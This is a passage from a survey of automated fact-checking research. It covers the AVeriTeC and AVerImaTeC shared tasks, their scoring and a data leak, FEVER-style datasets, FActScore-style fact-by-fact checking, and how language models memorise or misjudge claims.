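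Some datasets of real claims took their evidence from fact-checkers' own articles, which do not exist yet when a claim is new. In others, the evidence was insufficient for the verdict. Glockner and colleagues reviewed ten datasets of real misinformation and found that all of them had at least one of these faults.

### AVeriTeC: questions, answers and four verdicts

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) tried to avoid both faults in *AVeriTeC*, a dataset of 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, with evidence in the form of questions and answers. One annotator took a claim from a fact-checking article and added any context a reader would need. A second wrote questions, answered them using the article and the web, and chose a verdict. A third chose a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, another pair of annotators repeated the work, and if their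 verdicts also differed, the team discarded the claim. All evidence had to have been on the web before the claim was made.

The verdicts are Supported, Refuted, Not Enough Evidence and Conflicting Evidence/Cherrypicking. The last applies, for example, to a statement by the US congressman Morgan Griffith that the country had reduced its greenhouse gas emissions. The answers show that these emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but also that carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018.

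Automated web searches cost money, so for the 2024 contest the organisers supplied a knowledge store with an average of 955 web documents per claim. They used ChatGPT to write search queries based on the claim and the annotators' questions and answers, and collected the first page of Google results for each query. They also added the annotators' sources and, as distractors, results about similar people, dates and events. Teams could use the store, their own search engine or both.

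The store makes the task easier than checking a new claim, because it was built with queries that the first fact-checker to examine a claim does not have. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) tested different searches on 20 claims in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. Searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for only six. Questions written by a language model raised this to nine, and the annotators' questions raised it to 16. The full set of queries used to build the store found complete evidence for 19.

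### The AVeriTeC score

As in FEVER, a verdict counts only if the evidence is good enough. Two people rarely phrase a question and its answer in the same way, so the 2024 scorer used METEOR, a measure of word overlap from research on machine translation. An algorithm matched the annotators' question-answer pairs, one to one, with the system's first ten so as to maximise the total overlap. The evidence score was the average over the n reference pairs:

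evidence score = (1/n) × Σᵢ METEOR(reference pair i, its matched system pair)

A correct verdict counted only if this score was at least 0.25. Suppose three reference pairs have matches that score 0.40, 0.30 and 0.11. The average is 0.27, so a correct verdict earns the point. If the third match scored 0.02 instead, the average would be 0.24 and even a correct verdict would earn nothing.

The AVeriTeC score did not penalise extra questions, and the organisers found that submitting three copies of each question raised the baseline's score by half a point.

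### Results in 2024

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 submissions, 18 of which beat the baseline. The test set combined 1,000 claims from the original dataset with 1,215 newer ones.

| Team | Source of evidence | AVeriTeC score (%) | Original claims (%) | Newer claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUDA_MAI | Knowledge store | 63 | 61 | 64 |
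| HUMANE | Knowledge store | 57 | 55 | 58 |
| CTU AIC | Knowledge store | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| Dunamu-ml | Knowledge store | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Papelo | Google | 48 | 49 | 46 |
| Baseline | Knowledge store | 11 | 11 | 12 |

The leading systems relied mainly on large language models. TUDA_MAI used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write questions about the claim. A smaller model searched the knowledge store for texts with a similar meaning, and GPT-4o extracted answers from them and chose the verdict. HUMANE came second with Meta's Llama 3 models, which anyone can download.

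About 64% of the test claims are Refuted, which makes some of these scores less impressive. For the same reason, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) compares its results on 100 AVeriTeC claims with the 66% accuracy of always answering Refuted. In the contest, a system that always answered Refuted would also have needed evidence that passed the threshold. TUDA_MAI earned the point on 73% of the Refuted claims, so its evidence passed on at least that many. With the same evidence, always answering Refuted would have scored at least 47% (0.64 × 0.73), about the same as Papelo in fifth place.

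TUDA_MAI scored 12% on Not Enough Evidence claims and 19% on Conflicting Evidence/Cherrypicking. Papelo prevented its system from predicting either verdict because its language model predicted them too often.

Members of 13 teams also rated samples of each other's evidence. On 278 samples, the METEOR-based score had almost no correlation (0.005) with the raters' judgement of how much of the reference evidence was covered. One system's evidence contradicted the reference with different numbers but scored highly because the wording was similar. Another piece of evidence got top marks from the human rater but scored poorly because its phrasing and length differed from the reference. The ratings still put the teams in roughly the same order as the contest did. The score therefore seems usable for ranking systems, but it was a poor measure of the evidence for any single claim.

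### The leak in the knowledge store

During the contest, the organisers discovered that the store for some of the 1,215 newer claims contained pages published after the claim, because of an error with date formats. These pages included fact-checkers' articles about the claims that the systems had to check. The error did not affect the original 1,000 claims.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared the scores on the two groups. The average rose from 27% to 30%, the ranking was much the same, and SynApSe, a team that used Google, also improved. They concluded that the leak had no major effect on any group of participants.

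Their figures suggest that the leaked articles may have helped. The 12 systems known to have used the store scored an average of 5 points more on the newer claims, while the three that relied on Google scored slightly less on average (changes of +2, −1 and −3 points). Three systems are too few for a firm conclusion. The winner, TUDA_MAI, was also first on the unaffected claims, with 61%, so its lead does not depend on the leaked articles. The organisers have since released a corrected store.

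### The 2025 edition: open models and a new scorer

Systems built on closed models may cost more than a fact-checking organisation can afford, and they are hard to reproduce because the company can change or withdraw the model. In 2025 the organisers therefore required open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They ran each system themselves on a single graphics processor with 23 GB of memory. The systems had to take their evidence from the knowledge store and check 1,000 claims from 2024, averaging no more than one minute per claim. Teams could still use closed models to train their systems.

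The organisers also replaced METEOR with Ev2R, in which a language model splits the reference evidence into single facts and checks whether the system's evidence supports each one. The evidence score is the share of facts supported. A verdict counts only if this score exceeds 0.5.

This removes the penalty for different wording, but not for different evidence. In an example from Akhtar and colleagues, one answer gives South Africa's rank in alcohol consumption among African countries and another gives the average number of litres per person. Either might help check a claim about drinking there, but neither can be inferred from the other. In a new round of human ratings, the correlation with coverage was about 0.40, a clear improvement on 2024 but still modest.

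Seven teams submitted working systems, and six beat the baseline's 20.2%. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025), the winning team's paper, also gives scores by the old method:

| Team | Seconds per claim | Score with METEOR (%) | Official score with Ev2R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTU AIC | 54 | 41 | 33.2 |
| HUMANE | 29 | 45 | 27.1 |
| Yellow Flash | 32 | 16 | 25.3 |
| FZIGOT | 19 | 46 | 24.4 |
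| EFC | 7 | 49 | 20.5 |

The choice of scorer changed the ranking almost completely. EFC has the highest score of the five by the old method and the lowest by the new one. Usmanova and colleagues still used the METEOR method in 2026, so their AVeriTeC scores cannot be compared with the official 2025 results.

CTU AIC searched the store using the claim, then had Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, write the questions, answers and verdict together. When the organisers substituted GPT-4o, the score fell to 26.9%, and with the smaller GPT-4o-mini it was 31.8%. The comparison is rough because they had not adapted the system to these models, but the results don't suggest that the hardware limit held the winner back much. Numerical claims were a bigger problem for CTU AIC, which scored 17% on them and 40% on claims about events and properties. No system scored above 10% on either of the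 two rarer verdicts.

Qwen3's training data may also have included some of the answers, since it probably extends to March 2025, after the last test claim. Bakke and Heggelund, in the *Proceedings of the Eighth Fact Extraction and VERification Workshop (FEVER)* (2025), studied how much knowledge from training matters in the baseline system. Without any evidence, its Llama 3.1 model still reached a verdict on about half of the claims. They then had the model write imaginary fact-checking articles for, against or neutral towards each claim, which the system used to guide its search. About half of the evidence changed with the slant of the article, but the verdicts stayed largely the same. This might mean that the system can cope with one-sided evidence, or that its verdicts depend too little on the evidence.

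### AVerImaTeC: claims with images

The earlier tasks left out images, although *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 80% of claims online combine text with images or other media. A photograph in such a claim can be genuine but show another place or an earlier event, which a search for the claim's words may not reveal. To learn where a picture came from, fact-checkers often use reverse image search, which finds web pages containing the same or a similar picture. They had used it for 67% of the test claims.

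The dataset has 1,297 claims, 352 of them in the test set. For each claim, the knowledge store contains pages found by text search, pages found by reverse image search, and separate images. The organisers excluded fact-checking websites this time.

Systems return up to ten statements as evidence, with images where needed. Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 compares the text of these statements with the reference evidence. If the texts match and the reference includes an image, the model also rates how similar the two images are on a scale from 0 to 10, and a rating below 8 cancels the match. The evidence score is the share of reference statements that the system found. A correct verdict earns the point if that share is at least 0.3.

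Six teams submitted final systems, and all beat the baseline's 11.36%. HUMANE came first with 54.55%, three claims ahead of ADA-AGGR with 53.69%, followed by CTU AIC with 34.66%. The top two teams used closed models from Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, while the two teams known to have used open-weight models scored 25.57% and 23.58%. Many pages in the knowledge store were empty or contained only menus and cookie notices, so HUMANE downloaded them again with a program that controls a web browser. This added 24.4% more text about the claims and 15.7% more about the images.

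The systems did worst when the evidence was insufficient or contradictory. HUMANE got none of the roughly 21 Not Enough Evidence claims right, and the baseline scored 19% on them, higher than any contestant. Only HUMANE got any Conflicting Evidence/Cherrypicking claims right, about two out of seven. These groups are small, but the same weakness appeared in both AVeriTeC contests. It had little effect on the ranking because 78% of the test claims are Refuted.

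Human ratings cast some doubt on the order of the top two. Two people's ratings of the same evidence for coverage had a correlation of about 0.50, but the automatic scorer's correlation with human ratings was only 0.31 overall and 0.06 for HUMANE's evidence. HUMANE had returned only text, while some of the reference evidence included the claim's image. Raters often saw no need to repeat that image, but the scorer could count its absence as missing evidence. Cao and colleagues conclude that the scoring method is much less reliable for claims with images than for text.

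## FEVER in research on the factual accuracy of language models

The best systems in the later contests used language models, which also generate false statements. Research on factuality, meaning how well a model's statements agree with a source or with the facts, has used FEVER's data for testing. The field's main method of checking a model's answer resembles the FEVER task.

### Datasets on FEVER's pattern

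In 2021, Nørregaard and Derczynski applied the 2018 annotation procedure to Danish. *CFEVER* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used it to produce 30,012 claims from the Chinese Wikipedia. The claim writers altered claims in the same six ways, but had to negate them without simple words such as "not", which had revealed the label of many Refuted claims in English. Agreement on verdicts (kappa) was 0.79, compared with 0.68 for FEVER. BEVERS, a system from the 2023 workshop, had a label accuracy of 80.24% on FEVER but only 69.73% on the Chinese claims, though it had far fewer Chinese claims to train on. GPT-4, with a few labelled examples in its prompt, reached 48.40%.

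Most of FEVER's claims need evidence from only one Wikipedia page, so in 2020 Jiang and colleagues built HoVer, a set of 26,000 claims that require facts from several. On the Chinese data, which has the same imbalance as FEVER, Lin and colleagues found that BEVERS had a FEVER score of 70.54% on claims with evidence from one page and 21.93% on those with evidence from two. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) compares 16 language models on claims from HoVer and FEVEROUS.

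Climate-FEVER, which Diggelmann and colleagues released in 2020, pairs real claims about the climate with Wikipedia passages. When Usmanova and colleagues tested nine models on it, CTU AIC's winning system from 2025 was the most accurate, at only 45%. A model given only the claim reached 44.1%, so the retrieved evidence helped little. The first five results of CTU AIC's search contained only about a quarter of the annotated evidence. Across the four datasets in the study, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when the annotators' evidence replaced the retrieved evidence.

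### FEVER as a test of models

FEVER is part of two widely used collections of tests: KILT, for tasks that depend on knowledge from Wikipedia, and BEIR, for search methods on unfamiliar data. According to Usmanova and colleagues, a word-matching formula called BM25 beat neural search on most of BEIR's 18 test sets. The 2020 paper on retrieval-augmented generation also used FEVER as a test. In this method, a program finds relevant text and gives it to a language model before the model answers. The paper on ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and actions such as searches, used FEVER too.

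In November 2026, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* reported results for the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, a current open-weight model, on 100 FEVER claims. The model's label accuracy was 81% when it searched a store of 46 annotated passages and 62% when it searched all of Wikipedia. Nearly all of the drop came from the 34 NotEnoughInfo claims. The model got 24 of these right with the small store and six with Wikipedia. On the other 66 claims, its correct verdicts fell only from 57 to 56.

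NotEnoughInfo claims had been easy with the small store, because it held nothing on the subject of many of them. Wikipedia nearly always has something on the subject, and the model then tended to answer Supported or Refuted. The 2018 baseline made the same mistake. Some of the model's answers may still be right, because the 2018 organisers had found evidence for some NotEnoughInfo claims and the study did not check whether the model's answers had good evidence. *Hybrid Fact-Checking* (2025) reports a similar finding from a re-annotation of NotEnoughInfo claims, which human experts confirmed.

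More searching made little difference to accuracy. On another 216 FEVER claims, a version that planned its own searches was right 65.3% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a single search, a difference that could be due to chance. The version that planned its searches needed almost nine times as many calls to the model.

Much higher accuracy figures for FEVER usually come from an easier task. The claim-checking program in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) is 95.2% accurate, but it only has to separate Supported claims from all others. The paper merges Refuted with NotEnoughInfo because earlier research found the distinction highly subjective. On a set with equal numbers of the three verdicts, a program that always answered "unsupported" would score 67%.

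*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* also gave ten models identical evidence from small stores. Their accuracy on FEVER ranged from 72% to 85%, and a model with 20 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 122 billion. Eight of the ten models sometimes gave a verdict that contradicted their own assessment of the passages. For example, one claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The 9-billion-parameter model found the sentence that contradicts this and reasoned correctly that the claim is refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict.

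In other cases the model applied a stricter standard than the annotators. For example, the annotators took a passage describing *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film to refute the claim that it is a horror film, while the model answered NotEnoughInfo. The model's answer fits better with the rule that FEVER's creators illustrated with Shakira's nationality, because a film can be both science fiction and horror.

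### Checking an answer fact by fact

A FEVER system receives a claim that someone has already reduced to one fact. A chatbot's answer may contain dozens of facts, some right and some wrong, so a program must extract them before it can check them. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to do both in *FActScore* and tested it on biographies.

First, a language model splits the answer into short statements with one piece of information each. From "She was born in Lyon in 1950 and trained as a chemist", it would make one statement about the place, one about the year and one about the training. For each statement, the program retrieves passages from a chosen source, here Wikipedia. It then gives the passages and the statement to a language model and asks whether the statement is true or false. The score of an answer y is

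f(y) = (number of facts in y that the source supports) / (number of facts in y)

An answer with ten facts, seven of them supported, scores 70%. A model's FActScore is the average score of its answers.

Suppose Wikipedia contradicts two of the other three facts and does not mention the third. FEVER would label the first two Refuted and the third NotEnoughInfo. FActScore counts all three as "not supported", so a score of 70% does not mean 30% of the answer is false. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine. Sentences in Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Another seven, such as an actor's donations to charity, were missing from the relevant page, where one would expect to find them.

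To get reference scores, the team had human annotators check biographies of 183 people, at about $4 per biography. The table compares these scores with three automatic estimates. The Llama-based judge also calculates how probable the words of a fact are given the source, and accepts the fact only if both tests support it.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered (%) | 99.5 | 85.8 | 90.7 |
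| Facts per answer | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore from human annotators (%) | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Estimate by Llama with retrieval (%) | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| Estimate by ChatGPT with retrieval (%) | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| Estimate by ChatGPT without retrieval (%) | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |

These models date from 2022 and 2023, so the scores are of historical interest. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and all three models made more errors towards the end of an answer.

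According to the paper's abstract, the automatic method has an error below 2%. For each of the three chatbots, at least one judge came that close, but the Llama-based judge that was best for InstructGPT and ChatGPT underrated PerplexityAI by 10 points. The figure is also for the total score, where wrong judgements can cancel out. Random guessing, for example, would give InstructGPT an estimated score of 50%, only 7.5 points from the human result. The method is therefore better suited to ranking models than to identifying unreliable sentences.

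FActScore also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, so a model can improve its score by writing less or declining to answer. This matters for *LLMPEDIA* (2026), an encyclopedia of about 1.3 million articles that three families of models wrote from memory. A claim-by-claim check of a sample found that the models' main failure was omitting information rather than getting it wrong.

Min and colleagues cite FEVER as closely related work and credit fact verification research with the principle of judging support by a given source. They took the idea of splitting text from other papers, several of which are also about verifying claims, so FActScore is related to FEVER but does not extend it. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, also splits an answer into facts and checks each one against retrieved evidence, as Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leveraging LLM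 Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*. They object that retrieval can add up to several seconds per claim, a considerable delay for an answer with 35 facts, and that irrelevant passages can mislead the judge.

### Facts that lose their context

Splitting can change the meaning of an answer. For example, the program might shorten the invented sentence "Adults without liver disease can take this drug daily" to "Adults can take this drug daily". A source that warns liver patients against the drug would not support the shortened claim. *MedScore* (2025) documents such omitted conditions in medical answers, along with vague references and statements that the original sentence did not contain. Splitting can also repeat facts. If the program lists one of the seven supported facts in the earlier example twice, the score becomes 8/11, or 73%, although the answer is the same.

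One remedy is to add the missing context back to each fact. *DecMetrics* (2025) does this with a language model, and filters out unverifiable material such as hypothetical cases. *TriQua* (2026) gives the splitting model the user's question and the surrounding text, and has it keep details such as causes and sequence where a fact needs them. Neither approach settles how much context to include, since a fact with all of its context is no longer a single fact.

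*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. In its example, a claim about a man's comments omits that he made them in a podcast episode on electric vehicles, and the evidence for the claim supports a different verdict from the evidence for the original sentence. Researchers can test for this by fact-checking the claim with and without the context. This is less subjective than asking whether a claim is clear enough, but the result depends on a fact-checking system that makes mistakes.

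### When the source is wrong or out of date

A FActScore, like a FEVER verdict, shows whether text agrees with a source, not whether it is true. Min and colleagues assume that the user trusts the source, that the source does not contradict itself and that support is never debatable. Even biographies sometimes break these assumptions. Wikipedia's table of awards lists one award for the director of the film *Kick*, while the article's text mentions several. Min and colleagues advise against using FActScore for debatable subjects or with sources that often conflict.

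A verdict also needs a date, because its source can change. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, give the example of the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. Facebook removed posts with this claim in 2020 and allowed them again in May 2021, when the idea of a laboratory leak had begun to attract serious attention.

AVeriTeC's rules required all evidence to predate the claim. Lu and Setiawan tried to recover the publication dates of its web sources and found reliable signs of a date for 2,232 answers, 419 of which (18.8%) came from pages published after the claim. They did not verify a sample of these dates by hand. A language model judged 78.2% of claims correctly with only the earlier evidence and 84.4% with all of it. Lu and Setiawan attribute about half of this gain to hindsight and the rest to having more evidence.

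### Verdicts from memory

Language models learn from Wikipedia, so they can give the right verdict on a FEVER claim without using the evidence. The usual checks for leaked test data look for copied text. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) points out that these checks miss the problem, because a model can learn the facts behind a question without being trained on the question itself. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) uses the development sets of HoVer and FEVEROUS to try to limit memorisation, but this helps little if the model was trained on the Wikipedia pages that annotators used to write the claims.

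*Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization* (Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness), a paper from the 2026 FEVER workshop, found that two models judged most claims correctly without evidence. On 300 examples, GPT-4o-mini was right 71.67% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 74.67% when they saw only the claim. With evidence from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, they reached 84.33% and 84.00%. The evidence may not account for all of this gain of 9 to 13 points, because the models also reasoned step by step and cited facts when they had the graph.

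Lu and Setiawan tested whether such verdicts come from recalling particular events. They gave Qwen3-14B 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without evidence, then repeated the test with names replaced by placeholders. Overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of Supported claims that the model labelled correctly fell from 42.1% to 13.1%. For example, it rated the claim that Russia had developed a COVID-19 vaccine as true with the names included and as false with them replaced, with equal certainty each time.

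This is good evidence that the model relied on names, but not proof that it remembered each outcome. A claim without names is impossible to verify, and a model might reject it for that reason. Lu and Setiawan therefore ran the same test on an older model that could not have known the outcomes, and its results moved in the opposite direction. The experiment also provides little information about how much memory matters when a model has evidence. The MIT group's tests that swap the evidence while keeping the claim are more informative about this.

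Another answer is to use claims too recent to be covered by the model's training data. *VeriTaS* (2026) is a regularly updated collection of claims with text, images and video. On its latest claims, access to retrieval more than halved the error of Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the comparison. However, each set of claims will lose the advantage of being recent as newer models are trained on data that covers the events.

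Vazhentsev and colleagues use a model's memory to check claims. Their method, INTRA, uses the model's internal activations as it processes a claim. A simple classifier for each of the middle layers estimates the probability that the claim is true, and a regression combines the estimates. In a comparison of 18 methods on nine datasets, those based on internal activations generally did better than those based on the probabilities of the model's words, and INTRA performed best on average. These methods estimate how plausible a claim is according to the model, so they cannot replace the FEVER task, which also requires evidence that a reader can inspect.

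### Model errors at the FEVER workshop

Several recent workshop papers study why language models make false statements and how to detect them. In the 2025 *Proceedings of the Eighth Fact Extraction and VERification Workshop (FEVER)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute some errors to "knowledge overshadowing", in which well-known facts crowd out less prominent ones as a model generates text. They found that the error rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of the knowledge's popularity, the knowledge's length and the model's size. Changing how the model selects words improved factuality by 27.9%, 13.1% and 18.3% on three test sets.

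Larger models make more of these errors, which seems to contradict FActScore, where larger versions of the same model were more accurate. Both results can hold if biographies contain many facts that have no better-known rival. In the same volume, Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes tested two systems that correct errors in news summaries. The systems write questions about a summary, answer them using search engines and revise the text, applying the fact-checking procedure to editing.

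Language models can also be poor verifiers outside English. *When Scale Meets Diversity* (Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues, 2025) compared five models on claims in 25 languages with seven possible verdicts. XLM-R, a small model with 270 million parameters, achieved a macro-F1 of 57.7%, while the best of three language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters achieved 16.9%. Macro-F1 gives rare verdicts the same weight as common ones, and random guessing would score at most about 14%. The larger models made poor use of the evidence and tended to predict the most frequent verdicts. They were mid-sized models from 2024, so the result may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

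*The Energy of Falsehood* (Gautam, Talreja and Jha, 2026), a paper from that year's workshop, uses FEVER to test a method for detecting false statements. The method combines a classifier's confidence with a measure of how stable a claim is under a diffusion model, a type of model that generates text by removing noise. On FEVER, it has an AUROC of 0.725, meaning that it ranks a false claim as more suspicious than a true one in 72.5% of random pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This was the best result among methods that need no labelled training data, but only 1.5% better than the alternatives. On HoVer, the advantage was over 4%.
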